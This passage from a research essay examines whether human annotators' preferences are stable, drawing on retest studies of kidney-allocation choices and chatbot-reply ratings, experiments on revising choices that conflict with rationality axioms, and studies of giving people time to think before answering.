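| Same answer in two rounds | 70% | 70% |
| Same answer in three rounds | 55% | 55% |
| Same answer in ten rounds | 40% | 13% |

A developer's response should depend on why annotators contradict themselves. If 60% of annotators have no opinion, those annotators' answers are not evidence of what they want. If the question is at fault, the developer should rewrite it and keep the annotators, because dropping them would throw away real preferences. But two or three rounds give the same results in both cases, so most retests can't show which explanation is right.

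### Ten sessions of kidney allocation

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants read descriptions of two hypothetical patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' left and right positions.

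Three of the six comparisons were easy, and on these people made their usual choice about 99% of the time or more. On the three controversial ones, they departed from it 12 to 14% of the time. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues put the figure for controversial cases at around 10 to 18%. The samples were small, with 19 people in one analysis and 52 in the other.

These results don't fit either column of the table well. On each controversial comparison, between 15 and 23 people always chose the same patient, and another 20 to 25 did so at least 80% of the time but not always. Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 answers would reach 80% only about once in 85 attempts, so most people who contradicted themselves weren't answering at random. Bad wording can't fully explain the contradictions either, because the easy comparisons used the same wording and screen.

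Accidental clicks don't seem to be the cause. After each choice, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back, which they did in fewer than 2% of cases. The amount of information doesn't explain much either, since the patients in one of the easy comparisons differed in as many ways as those in the controversial ones.

A better explanation is that the controversial choices were close. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much priority that person gave each patient. People were more consistent when the estimated priorities of the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial comparisons). People who are nearly indifferent may also have a steady policy of picking either patient.

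Discarding inconsistent answers is risky because people contradict themselves most often on the closest comparisons, which are also the most informative about how they weigh one consideration against another. If one patient has more dependants and would also live longer, choosing her reveals little about how someone weighs dependants against years of life.

Both kidney studies measure stability as the share of a person's answers that match their most frequent choice. This share is higher than the chance that two of their answers agree. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time gives the same answer twice 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The measure also overstates stability more when people give fewer answers. Someone answering by coin toss would score about 66% on average after six answers and 62% after ten.

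### What predicts a repeated answer

Keswani and colleagues ran a similar study with many more people. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. People departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

The researchers then predicted each person's stability on each repeated comparison from three measurements:

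$$\text{stability} = 0.967 - 0.043 \times \text{difficulty} - 0.117 \times \text{entropy} - 0.081 \times \text{response time}$$

Difficulty is minus the size of the person's estimated utility difference, so a Δ of 3 or −3 gives a difficulty of −3. Entropy measures how evenly she spreads her decisions over the patients' eight features. Response time runs from 0 for her fastest answers to 1 for her slowest.

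Two of the three measurements are therefore measures of intensity. Predicted stability rises by 8.6 percentage points when Δ goes from 1 to 3, and by 8.1 points from a person's slowest answers to her fastest. We would expect both results if the retest were largely another measure of how strongly people prefer one patient.

The effect of Δ is smaller than the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Under that formula, someone with a Δ of 1 picks her favourite 73% of the time and someone with a Δ of 3 picks it 95% of the time, a difference of 22 points. Errors in the estimates of Δ probably explain some of this shortfall. Because of those errors, response time may also reflect differences in intensity that the estimates missed, so its separate effect isn't evidence that the retest measures anything besides intensity.

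Boerstler and colleagues found a related pattern in individual answers. On one controversial comparison, answers that matched a person's usual choice took 9.1 seconds on average, while the others took 13.7. The simple drift-diffusion model predicts no gap for one person answering one question. But people with weak preferences answer more slowly and depart from their usual choice more often, so pooling everyone's answers could produce the gap.

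The effect of entropy is more troubling if stability is meant to indicate reflection. The regression predicts that a person who gives all eight features equal weight (entropy 2.08) would be about 24 points less stable than one who decides on a single feature (entropy 0). Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more children may therefore look far more reliable than someone who considers all eight features.

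Some of this may be an artefact. If a person answers carelessly, the fitted model will spread its weights over features she never considered, so noisy answers can be a cause of high entropy as well as a result of it. Either way, a developer who selects for stability will tend to favour people with simple rules.

### Repeating an answer and keeping a rule

Both kidney studies also looked for changes in how people decide. Keswani and colleagues took the models they had fitted to each participant's 60 answers per session and used them to predict her choices in 10,000 random comparisons. They call the agreement between these predictions model stability, after correcting it for chance:

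$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the models for two sessions agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. Model stability uses all 60 comparisons, while response stability uses only the six repeated ones.

The two measures correlate fairly strongly (0.65), but not perfectly. Splitting participants at the middle of each scale gives four groups:

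| | Session models agree more | Session models agree less |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeats answers more** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Repeats answers less** | 55 people | 153 people |

A simple retest is most likely to misclassify the 55 people who often changed their answers but had relatively steady models. They may have had settled priorities that made the repeated comparisons close, much as the tea drinker has a settled taste that only slightly favours tea. The 49 people who rarely changed their answers but had less steady models show that priorities can change without changing the answers to six repeated questions. Someone might stop caring about waiting times and still pick the same patient, because that patient also has more dependants.

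The table doesn't show how many people are unstable in absolute terms, because splitting them at the median puts about half in each group regardless of how stable they are.

Model stability is also hard to interpret, because 60 noisy answers give only a rough estimate of someone's priorities. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with simulated participants who applied one fixed rule perfectly. In the larger study, models of separate sessions agreed on 88.6% of comparisons when the sessions came from the same simulated participant, 79.6% when they came from the same real person, and 73.4% when they came from two different people.

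Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 88.6% and 79.6% as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated participants chose without any noise. A real person whose priorities stayed constant but whose choices were somewhat noisy would also fall below 88.6%, so a fairer test would add a realistic amount of noise to the simulated choices.

The small gap between these figures understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare one person's sessions drew on only one session each. Having less data lowers a person's measured agreement with herself.

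Predicting later answers gives better evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 people who scored low on both kinds of stability, errors increased with time since training in three of four cases. Constant noise wouldn't cause that increase, but the answers might have become noisier as people tired. Even a real change of priorities needn't come from reflection.

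### Ratings of chatbot replies

Kidney allocation is very different from comparing chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for retests in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person scored similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

They chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in people's scores, and they describe it as more than ordinary noise. That description seems too strong, because if score changes followed a bell curve around zero, about a third would be at least that large.

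By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) were inconsistent. The prompts were identical in 135 of these pairs, but the replies were identical in only 65, so most weren't retests. In the other 70, the annotator may have given different scores because the replies differed. Of the 65 pairs with identical replies, 44 also came from the same chatbot model and were true repeats.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so they can't show how often people contradict themselves, but they do show how large the contradictions can get. The scores differ by 35 points on average. The cases include the greeting that one annotator scored 10, 50 and 100. Another annotator gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about whether one can bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find).

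Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as measurement artefacts such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They note that content type strongly predicted the classification. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, while none of the cases about opinions, values or creative tasks were.

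This result follows partly from how Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases. To decide whether a case was a non-attitude, they asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They thought nobody could have one about a greeting, but some people can't stand a cheerful chatbot. Plenty of people also have no view about whether Kanye West is a good role model, a question whose answer one annotator scored 87 and 54. We can't tell from the scores alone which annotator had an opinion. The researchers acknowledge that their classification is an interpretation and that they can't observe what people were thinking.

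Achen's objection applies here too. How to score "Hi there! How can I help you today?" out of 100 is a poor question, and a rater may reasonably answer it differently depending on what else is on the screen. Her answers might become much more consistent if she had to choose between that greeting and a curt one.

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts that they judged equivalent. Two pairs gave similar rates of large disagreement for what look like different reasons:

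| Pair of prompts | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average harm ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

People's changes nearly cancelled out for the app, as noise would, but the average for the reactor fell by 15 points, so people tended to move in the same direction there. Either the wording influenced them or they didn't think the prompts were equivalent. One of the reactor prompts is a request for a way to ignore alarms, which may sound worse.

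Removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This finding relies on an inconsistency ratio rather than on asking people again. The ratio divides the spread of an annotator's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the spread expected from a random selection of her ratings.

An annotator can have a high ratio because she reads carefully. Suppose she scores five prompts about self-harm 5, 30, 60, 90 and 100 because they range from advice on prevention to detailed instructions. She would give the same scores next week. Another annotator scores all five 100 as soon as he sees the topic. His ratio is zero, so he counts as more consistent than she does.

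The figure of 18.6% may also combine two comparisons. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the majority changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Those 28 changes equal 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. If the figure was calculated this way, removing only the less consistent annotators changed the majority for about 11% of prompts.

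### What a retest reveals about margin labels

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has the cleanest retest of chatbot preferences. In this three-day retest, people repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones.

The Bradley-Terry model makes it possible to work back from these results to a Δ. If a person gives the same answer twice with probability A, she picks her favourite with probability (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, and Δ follows from that:

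| First answer | Same reply chosen again | Implied Δ | 95% range for Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.4 |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 0.9 | 0 to 1.7 |

"Much better" seems to indicate a preference about twice as strong as "slightly better". But the ranges overlap, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Even that estimate assumes the 75 comparisons are independent, although they all came from the same ten people.

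Another reason the Δs are only illustrations is that people could also answer "about the same", and anyone who did so the second time was counted as not repeating her choice. Moving from "slightly better" to a tie isn't much of a reversal, so the table probably understates Δ, especially for the weaker label.

The best use of a retest may still be as an acknowledged measure of intensity. With enough repeats, a developer could estimate the margin for each preference-strength label instead of guessing values such as 1 and 3.

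Retesting needn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a different session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank the rest. If an annotator's true rate of giving the same answer twice is 80%, her measured rate on 20 repeats could easily fall between about 60% and 95%.

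### Dogma, habit, memory and second thoughts

A person can give the same answer repeatedly for reasons that have nothing to do with reflection. Someone who would never give a kidney to a heavy drinker, and refuses to consider any other feature, will give the same answer in all ten sessions whenever only one of the two patients drinks heavily. Someone who reached the same rule after years of treating patients will do the same, so a retest can't distinguish between them.

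In *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (2021), Andrew Luttrell and LaCount Togans found that people's attitudes change less over time when they regard them as a matter of morality. That would help to preserve a prejudice as well as a refusal to betray a friend.

Habits also produce consistent answers on a retest. An annotator who always picks the reply with bullet points will pick it again next month. Swapping the replies between left and right reveals a habit of clicking on one side, but not a habit of picking bullet points, because the bullet points move with the reply.

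Remembering an earlier answer has a similar effect and is easier to measure. Suppose an annotator has a Δ of 1, so she would normally repeat her answer 61% of the time. If she remembers 40% of her answers and deliberately repeats those, her rate rises to 76%, which would suggest a Δ of 1.8. Longer gaps between sessions reduce this problem but also give her preferences more time to change.

The opposite mistake is to penalise someone for changing their mind after reflection. A participant might favour the patient with more children for five sessions, then realise that she has been treating childless people as if their lives mattered less, and favour the other patient for the next five. Her stability would be 50%, the lowest possible score, although she changed her mind only once and for a good reason.

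The order of her answers contains information that the score omits. Five choices of each patient can be arranged in 252 ways, and only two of them contain a single switch, so that pattern would be very unlikely if she were choosing at random. A developer who sees it should ask what happened, and in most cases should probably use the later answers. Developers will rarely have ten answers to the same question, but even three or four can help distinguish a lasting change from wavering.

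In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed studies that asked people more than once which treatments they would want near the end of life. Preferences were more stable among people who had done advance care planning, which usually involves thinking through the options and discussing them with family or doctors.

This is encouraging, because we would expect it if reflection produced lasting preferences. But people with strong views about life support may also be the most likely to make a plan. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare planners and non-planners whose preferences were equally strong at the start.

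## Showing people that their choices conflict

A retest can leave a developer with two contradictory answers from the same annotator and no way to tell which she would stand by. The developer can then show her both answers and ask. Economists have done this for decades with choices between lotteries, where they can define exactly when two answers conflict. If someone changes an answer after seeing the conflict, economists often take the change as evidence that the original answer was a mistake.

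### Rules first, then choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, took 110 people, mostly students, through three steps:

1. They looked at general rules for choosing. For each rule, they decided whether to have the experimenters apply it on their behalf or to make the choice themselves.
2. They chose between lotteries. The questions came from earlier studies in which people had often broken the rules.
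3. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had selected, they saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

A random draw at the end decided which decision the experimenters paid out, so selecting a rule she disliked could cost a participant money.

One of the rules was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. Here are three lotteries from a later experiment, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026):

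- A pays €9 for certain.
- B pays €14 with a 70% chance and €3 otherwise.
- C pays €24 with a 40% chance and €5 otherwise.

Suppose a participant selects the rule. She then picks A over B because she doesn't want to end up with €3, and B over C because C will probably pay only €5. But when she compares A with C, €24 looks so much better than €9 that she picks C. On the last screen, she learns that the rule would have given her A. She can switch to A, reverse one of her other two choices, drop the rule, or decide that she is happy to choose in a circle.

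Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a reversed version of each axiom, or basic rule of rational choice. One of these "control axioms" is "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A". They made the control axioms deliberately unattractive, so if people select them anyway, or change their choices to fit them, the likely causes are confusion, a liking for rules in general, or a wish to please the experimenters.

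### How people resolved the conflicts

People selected the ordinary rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time. But people who had selected a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't selected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

There were 468 conflicts with the ordinary rules. In 47% of them, people changed their choices to fit the rule. They gave up the rule in 13% and left the conflict standing in 37%. With the reversed rules, they changed their choices to fit in only 20% of 124 conflicts and gave up the rule in 35%. These averages conceal large differences between the rules:

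| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same option whenever the same pair comes up | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you choose an option from three, still choose it when one of the others is gone | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
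| Transitivity | Don't choose in a circle | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence | Ignore a change to a part that both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | Keep your choice when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | Choose the lottery with the better chances of reaching every amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |

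People can leave a conflict unresolved without having thought about it and accepted it. In a second version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they selected more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last. Tiredness probably explains much of that rise.

### Two rules out of six

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reran the original analysis and got the same results. They then corrected two weaknesses. The original tests had treated several conflicts from one person as if they came from different people, and had given more weight to rules with more lottery questions. After the corrections, people still changed their choices to fit ordinary rules more often than reversed ones overall. But in separate tests of each rule, the difference was clear only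 for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

They also recruited a new online sample of 451 people and tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. On average, people corrected 21% of their conflicts with the rule by changing their choices, and 7% of their conflicts with its reverse. In the original laboratory data, the same calculation gives 71% and 17%. So the effect appeared again but was much smaller.

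Inattention may be part of the reason, because 51% of the new sample selected the reversed rule. Under that rule, someone who picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice would get coffee once the juice ran out. It is unlikely that half of the participants wanted this, so many of them had probably misunderstood the rule or were not paying attention.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct conflicts only when a rule is simple enough for them to see what went wrong. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to follow. They also suggest that people who break independence may be rejecting it. We can't tell from the revisions which is right, since people will leave their choices alone whether they misunderstand the on-screen explanation or disagree with it.

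### Do people see a changed answer as a mistake?

The consistency rule is the closest to a retest, because it is about giving the same answer to the same question. In the original experiment, people made their choices match in 79% of the 52 conflicts, and nobody gave up the rule. At first sight, this strongly suggests that people regard a changed answer as a mistake.

This result is hard to compare with anything. Only about 5% of the participants selected the reversed rule. They had seven conflicts in total and resolved three by changing their choices to fit the rule. Bayle and colleagues found no significant difference between consistency and its reverse, but with so few cases they could have missed a large one. The 79% might reflect a real wish to give one settled answer, or it might partly reflect a tendency to go along with whatever rule is on the screen.

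Herweg and colleagues found contrary evidence. In one part of their experiment, 112 people saw some pairs of lotteries twice in identical form, and 30 of them contradicted themselves at least once. The researchers then let everyone revise their choices and decide again whether they wanted the rule. In 71.4% of the cases they could classify clearly, people kept contradicting themselves and didn't want the rule. That percentage is based on at most 30 people, some of whom may have thought the two lotteries equally good and seen no reason to pick the same one each time.

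There is therefore no good evidence on whether people who change their answers on a retest see the change as a mistake. A developer who treats every contradiction as an error assumes something the annotators may not believe.

### When people have a reason to break the rule

Someone might have a reason not to correct choices that violate independence. Suppose she prefers $10 for certain to an 80% chance of $15. Mixing both options with a 75% chance of nothing turns them into a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $15. Under independence, she should still prefer the chance of $10. But she may have preferred the original $10 because it was certain, and after the mixing it no longer is.

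In *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against a close relative of this rule. Few people revised their choices to follow it. The study had only 29 participants and used imaginary money, so it was weak evidence by itself. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball point out in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020) that a second experiment also had puzzling results. In one of its two problems, most people chose as the rule requires even though they found the argument against it more compelling.

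Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated the work with real money and many more people in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024), and violations persisted. In an earlier version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) report that people systematically broke the rule only after reading the arguments. If so, thinking about the arguments produced the violations, and a developer who assumed that reflection always moves people towards the rule would have corrected their choices in the wrong direction.

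The 2026 version of the Bayreuth paper reports a larger test of whether people break rules on purpose. Herweg and colleagues kept the three steps but dropped the reversed rules, which they suspected had made the ordinary ones look better by comparison. They showed most participants the lotteries in a way that revealed what they would have won by choosing differently. A participant could then see that following a rule would sometimes leave her with €0 when the other lottery would have paid €30, and she might break the rule to avoid regretting her choice. Everyone revisited all their choices, whether or not they conflicted with a rule.

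The researchers called a violation intentional if, at the end, the person didn't want the rule and still broke it, and a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and following it. By this standard, about 70% of the clear-cut violations were intentional.

Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck arises because the two teams counted different people. The percentages imply about 167 intentional violations and 73 mistakes. In about 118 of the 167, the person had declined the rule from the start, so Nielsen and Rehbeck would never have shown them a conflict. Among people who had selected the rule, mistakes outnumber intentional violations about 71 to 49.

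The label "intentional" also covers people who did nothing. If someone declined a rule, broke it and then clicked through the last step without reading, Herweg and colleagues would count her violation as intentional. In the original experiment, someone who selected a rule and then clicked through would count as leaving a conflict unresolved. Cases in which people acted are the most informative. In the Bayreuth data, about 49 of the intentional violations came from people who had selected the rule and then gave it up. Giving up the rule is better evidence that they stood by their choices.

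### Retirement plans

Benjamin and colleagues tested whether people would correct conflicts between their choices without seeing an abstract rule. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary retirement investments, and presented the same investments in several ways. For example, one screen showed a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, and another showed the combined 25% chance. When a student's choices differed, the researchers showed her both choices and asked whether the situations were different enough for it to make sense to choose differently.

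They also showed students pairs of choices that already agreed, as a placebo. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9% of the placebo pairs. So an invitation to revise was not enough alone to make people change their answers.

But the placebo didn't control for the wording of the message. For a conflicting pair, the screen said that the student had chosen one option in one question "but in another question" had chosen the other. A student could easily have read "but" as a hint that something was wrong. The placebo screen, which reported that she had chosen the same option twice, contained no such hint.

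Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies that students showed fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. The one kind that didn't fall was letting an earlier decision to turn down a safe investment affect later choices, which had a rate of 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. These inconsistencies may reflect a real preference, although turning down the safe investment made some students bolder and others more cautious.

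The researchers assumed that revised choices are closer to a person's idealised preferences. If so, a person's final choices in the two sessions should agree more than their first choices did. Agreement did rise, but only from 68.1% to 72.2%, even though people removed nearly two-thirds of their inconsistencies. The rise was only slightly larger, from 72.5% to 77.7%, for students who faced the same sums of money in both sessions, so different sums can't explain why it was so small.

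The participant whose choices between A, B and C formed a cycle could remove the conflict by reversing any one of the three. Depending on which she reversed, her favourite would be the certain €9, the lottery with €14 or the one with €24. All three repairs are equally consistent, so making one of them doesn't show that she has found what she wants.

The students' own explanations were mixed too. When they revised a choice, they said 45.7% of the time that their first choice had been a mistake, and 38.4% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take this as a sign that people had come to understand their preferences better, but the experiment might also have given them new ones.

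### Moral judgements

People also correct conflicts in their moral views, even when nobody points the conflicts out. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports three studies with 148, 451 and 1,313 participants. In the largest, people used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. A pair might describe the same outcome once as lives saved and once as lives lost. People gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of the pairs.

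They then judged the cases again under one of three conditions:

| Second round | Average inconsistency score, first round | Second round | Average reduction per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens, as before | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% |
| Both cases of a pair on one screen | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% |
| Both on one screen, after people had checked their first answers for consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% |

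The score adds up the gaps between people's answers to the paired cases, so it can range from 0 to 25. Noise alone should not change the average. People clearly did better when they saw the cases together than when they saw them separately. The third group improved further, but the researchers couldn't rule out chance as the reason (p = 0.069).

People who recognised an inconsistency in their answers reduced it more than those who didn't. But some who recognised it didn't reduce it, and other people became more consistent without recognising any problem. So asking annotators whether their answers conflict doesn't reliably predict which answers they will change. The result for separate screens also suggests that people don't need an explicit hint to become more consistent, which is some evidence against the idea that they revise only to please the researcher. It doesn't show that their second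 answers were better, since someone can make two judgements match by changing the one that was right.

### Why people revise

A person who sees that her choices conflict may change an answer because she has thought about it and found an error, because she is deferring to the experimenters, or because she dislikes looking inconsistent.

Deference to the experimenter was an obvious problem in early work. In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968), Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed the rules with business executives for about half an hour before letting them revise. Later researchers worried that he had steered the executives. Nielsen and Rehbeck's design reduces this risk because the participant selected the rule herself earlier and can resolve the conflict by dropping it. If she thinks she ought to change something, she has no obvious hint about whether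 to change the rule or her choices.

The reversed rules give a rough idea of how much deference remains. People changed their choices to fit them in 20% of conflicts, compared with 47% for the ordinary rules. If the 20% came entirely from confusion and rule-following, and these affected the ordinary rules equally, the appeal of the rules themselves would account for the other 27 percentage points. The gap was similar among people who selected both a rule and its reverse (40% for the rule, 19% for the reverse), so the difference isn't only due to unusual people selecting the reversed rules.

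This subtraction fails if participants defer selectively. Someone who wants to look sensible can tell that "don't choose in a circle" is more respectable than the opposite rule, and may follow only the respectable one. Benjamin and colleagues also object that a plausible rule is an argument for itself, while the original experiment included no argument against it. Letting people drop the rule doesn't solve the problem of participants wanting to look consistent, because they can remove the inconsistency either by dropping the rule or by changing their choice.

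Nielsen and Rehbeck found another reason for doubt when they gave 500 people online the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. High scores suggest that people check their first impressions. This part of the study examined only one ordinary rule, independence. When shown that their choices conflicted with it, people with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the rule 36% of the time and gave up the rule 17% of the time. People with above-average scores changed their choices 27% of the time and gave up the rule 30% of the time.

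If reflection led people to accept the rule, the high scorers should have changed their choices more often. Low scorers may have deferred to the rule, but they may also have made more careless choices and so had more to correct. If they were simply deferring, they should have deferred to the reversed rule too, but the researchers found no significant link with test scores there.

### Weak preferences conflict more often

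Intensity affects which conflicts people see. Suppose someone slightly prefers A to B and B to C, with a utility difference Δ of 0.5 in each case and 1 between A and C. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, noise alone will make her choose in a circle 21% of the time, but only 3% of the time if all the differences are four times as large. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants made a similar observation, that the choices that conflicted with the rule were the ones that had "troubled me most to choose".

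Revision rates therefore mostly reflect choices that people found close, and may reveal little about cravings. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, could prefer milk to juice, juice to water and milk to water every time. No consistency rule would prompt him to reconsider, although all three choices depend on his not knowing that he is dehydrated.

The method could be more useful for mild tastes, which a retest filter tends to discard. If a developer shows the tea drinker her two contradictory answers, she may say at once that she meant tea, and her preference can stay in the dataset.

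For this to work with chatbot replies, the annotator needs to be able to say that either answer is fine, that she doesn't know, or that the two situations differ. The developer should also show her some pairs of answers that already agree, using wording no more suggestive than the wording for conflicts. Some weeks later, the developer can ask the original question again without showing her any earlier answers. If she had revised only to make her answers match, she might contradict herself again, whereas a preference she had really settled should reappear.

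## Asking people to think longer or give reasons

A developer can also ask an annotator to reconsider without suggesting that anything is wrong with her answer, for example by telling her to take until tomorrow, think carefully, or explain her choice. Each request could change her answer in a different way, so keeping the answer means something different in each case, although people often treat them all as one request to "reflect".

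| Request | What could change her answer | What it would show if she kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Her mood passes, the person asking goes away, and she may talk to friends | The preference was probably more than a mood or a wish to please |
| Think | She remembers things she knew but had ignored | Nothing that came to mind was enough to change her answer |
| Explain | She looks for reasons she can put into words | She can defend the choice |

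Waiting would probably stop the sender of the furious message, but none of the three requests would tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated.

### A night to decide

The best evidence on waiting comes from surveys that ask people what they would pay for something. In 1992, Dale Whittington and colleagues asked people in Anambra State, Nigeria, how much they would pay for public taps or private water connections. Half answered during the interview, and the other half heard the same description but answered the next day. According to Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2011), in *Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"*, those who waited offered about 37% less for public taps and 32% less for private connections.

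Cook and colleagues found a similar pattern for cholera and typhoid vaccines in India, Bangladesh, Mozambique and Vietnam. On average, their estimates of what people would pay for their own vaccine were 41% lower when people had a night to think, or 36% lower without one extreme estimate from Vietnam. Many of the separate comparisons were not statistically significant, though they mostly showed reductions too. But a study in Ghana found a reduction only for sewer connections, and only among people who already had piped water.

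In these studies, different people answered with and without a night to think, so nobody had an earlier answer to defend, as they might if asked twice. But the results show only the average change. If 60% of one group say yes immediately and 45% of a similar group say yes the next day, a night's wait would have turned at least 15 people in 100 from yes to no, but it could have turned 30 to no and 15 to yes. A developer who wants to know which records to trust would need each annotator's answers from before and after the wait.

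It is also unclear how much of the change came from good reflection. An interviewer who spends half an hour in someone's home describing a vaccine makes the vaccine seem important and refusing it awkward. The next day, people may remember what else they need to buy. But most of those who waited also consulted their families, so some may have reported what the household wanted. Others may have learned new facts or worked out which answer would serve them best, although group interviews in Nigeria found no sign of such strategic answers.

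People who had waited were more certain of their answers, which could mean that they had worked out what they wanted or only that their relatives had agreed with them. Nobody could buy the vaccines at the time, so the researchers couldn't check whether the lower offers were closer to what people would pay. An annotator rating replies alone has no interviewer to please, so waiting might change her answers less.

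### "Never" and its exceptions

People sometimes claim that no benefit could justify a certain action, such as cutting down an old forest. Psychologists call this a protected value, because the person refuses to trade it against anything else. Her utility difference Δ is infinite, which is the strongest intensity a person can express.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how firmly people hold such values. They asked 50 students about 13 actions, and the students answered "never acceptable" 57% of the time. The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would make each action they had ruled out acceptable. The students found one for about half of these actions, but changed only about 10% of their "never" answers.

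In a later experiment with 63 people, some participants looked for exceptions to only half of the eight items. On those items, the share of "never" answers fell from 48% to 34%, while on the others it went from 46% to 47%. So the fall wasn't just a result of answering twice. People also didn't seem to start looking for exceptions to the other items after finding one.

Everyone who looked for exceptions gave 51 "never" answers between them at the start:

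| What happened when they looked | Answers |
|---|---|
| They found an exception and gave up "never" | 17 |
| They found an exception and kept "never" | 16 |
| They found no exception and kept "never" | 18 |

Seventeen answers moved from "never" to "acceptable", and only four moved the other way. McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of switch, gives (17 − 4)²/21, or about 8. Noise alone would produce a result this large about once in 200 experiments, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because each person gave several answers.

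This is fairly direct evidence that people can give up an extreme conviction after a minute's thought, without learning any new facts. It also shows that persistence is ambiguous. The 16 answers in the middle row passed the test, although the people who gave them had just described a case where they thought the action would be acceptable. They may have found their own examples too far-fetched to matter, or not noticed the contradiction.

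But the request was one-sided. Baron and Leshner told people that others might be able to imagine large enough benefits, and asked only for reasons to give way. Asking people to imagine the worst consequences might have produced more "never" answers. People may also have given up less than the numbers indicate. *Protected Values* (1997) proposes that these values express rules about actions rather than their consequences. Someone who refuses to buy clothes made by children could admit that she would buy them to save a thousand lives, and still refuse every time she shops. She would have corrected an exaggeration without changing any preference a developer is likely to record.

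### When thinking strengthens a first impression

Baron and Leshner told people what to look for, but people who are free to think whatever they like often collect support for what they already feel. In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues asked some participants to think about a likeable or an unlikeable partner, and distracted others. Those who had time to think liked the likeable partner more and the unlikeable one less. In further experiments, attitudes became more extreme as thinking time rose from 30 to 90 seconds, and again from 90 to 180 seconds.

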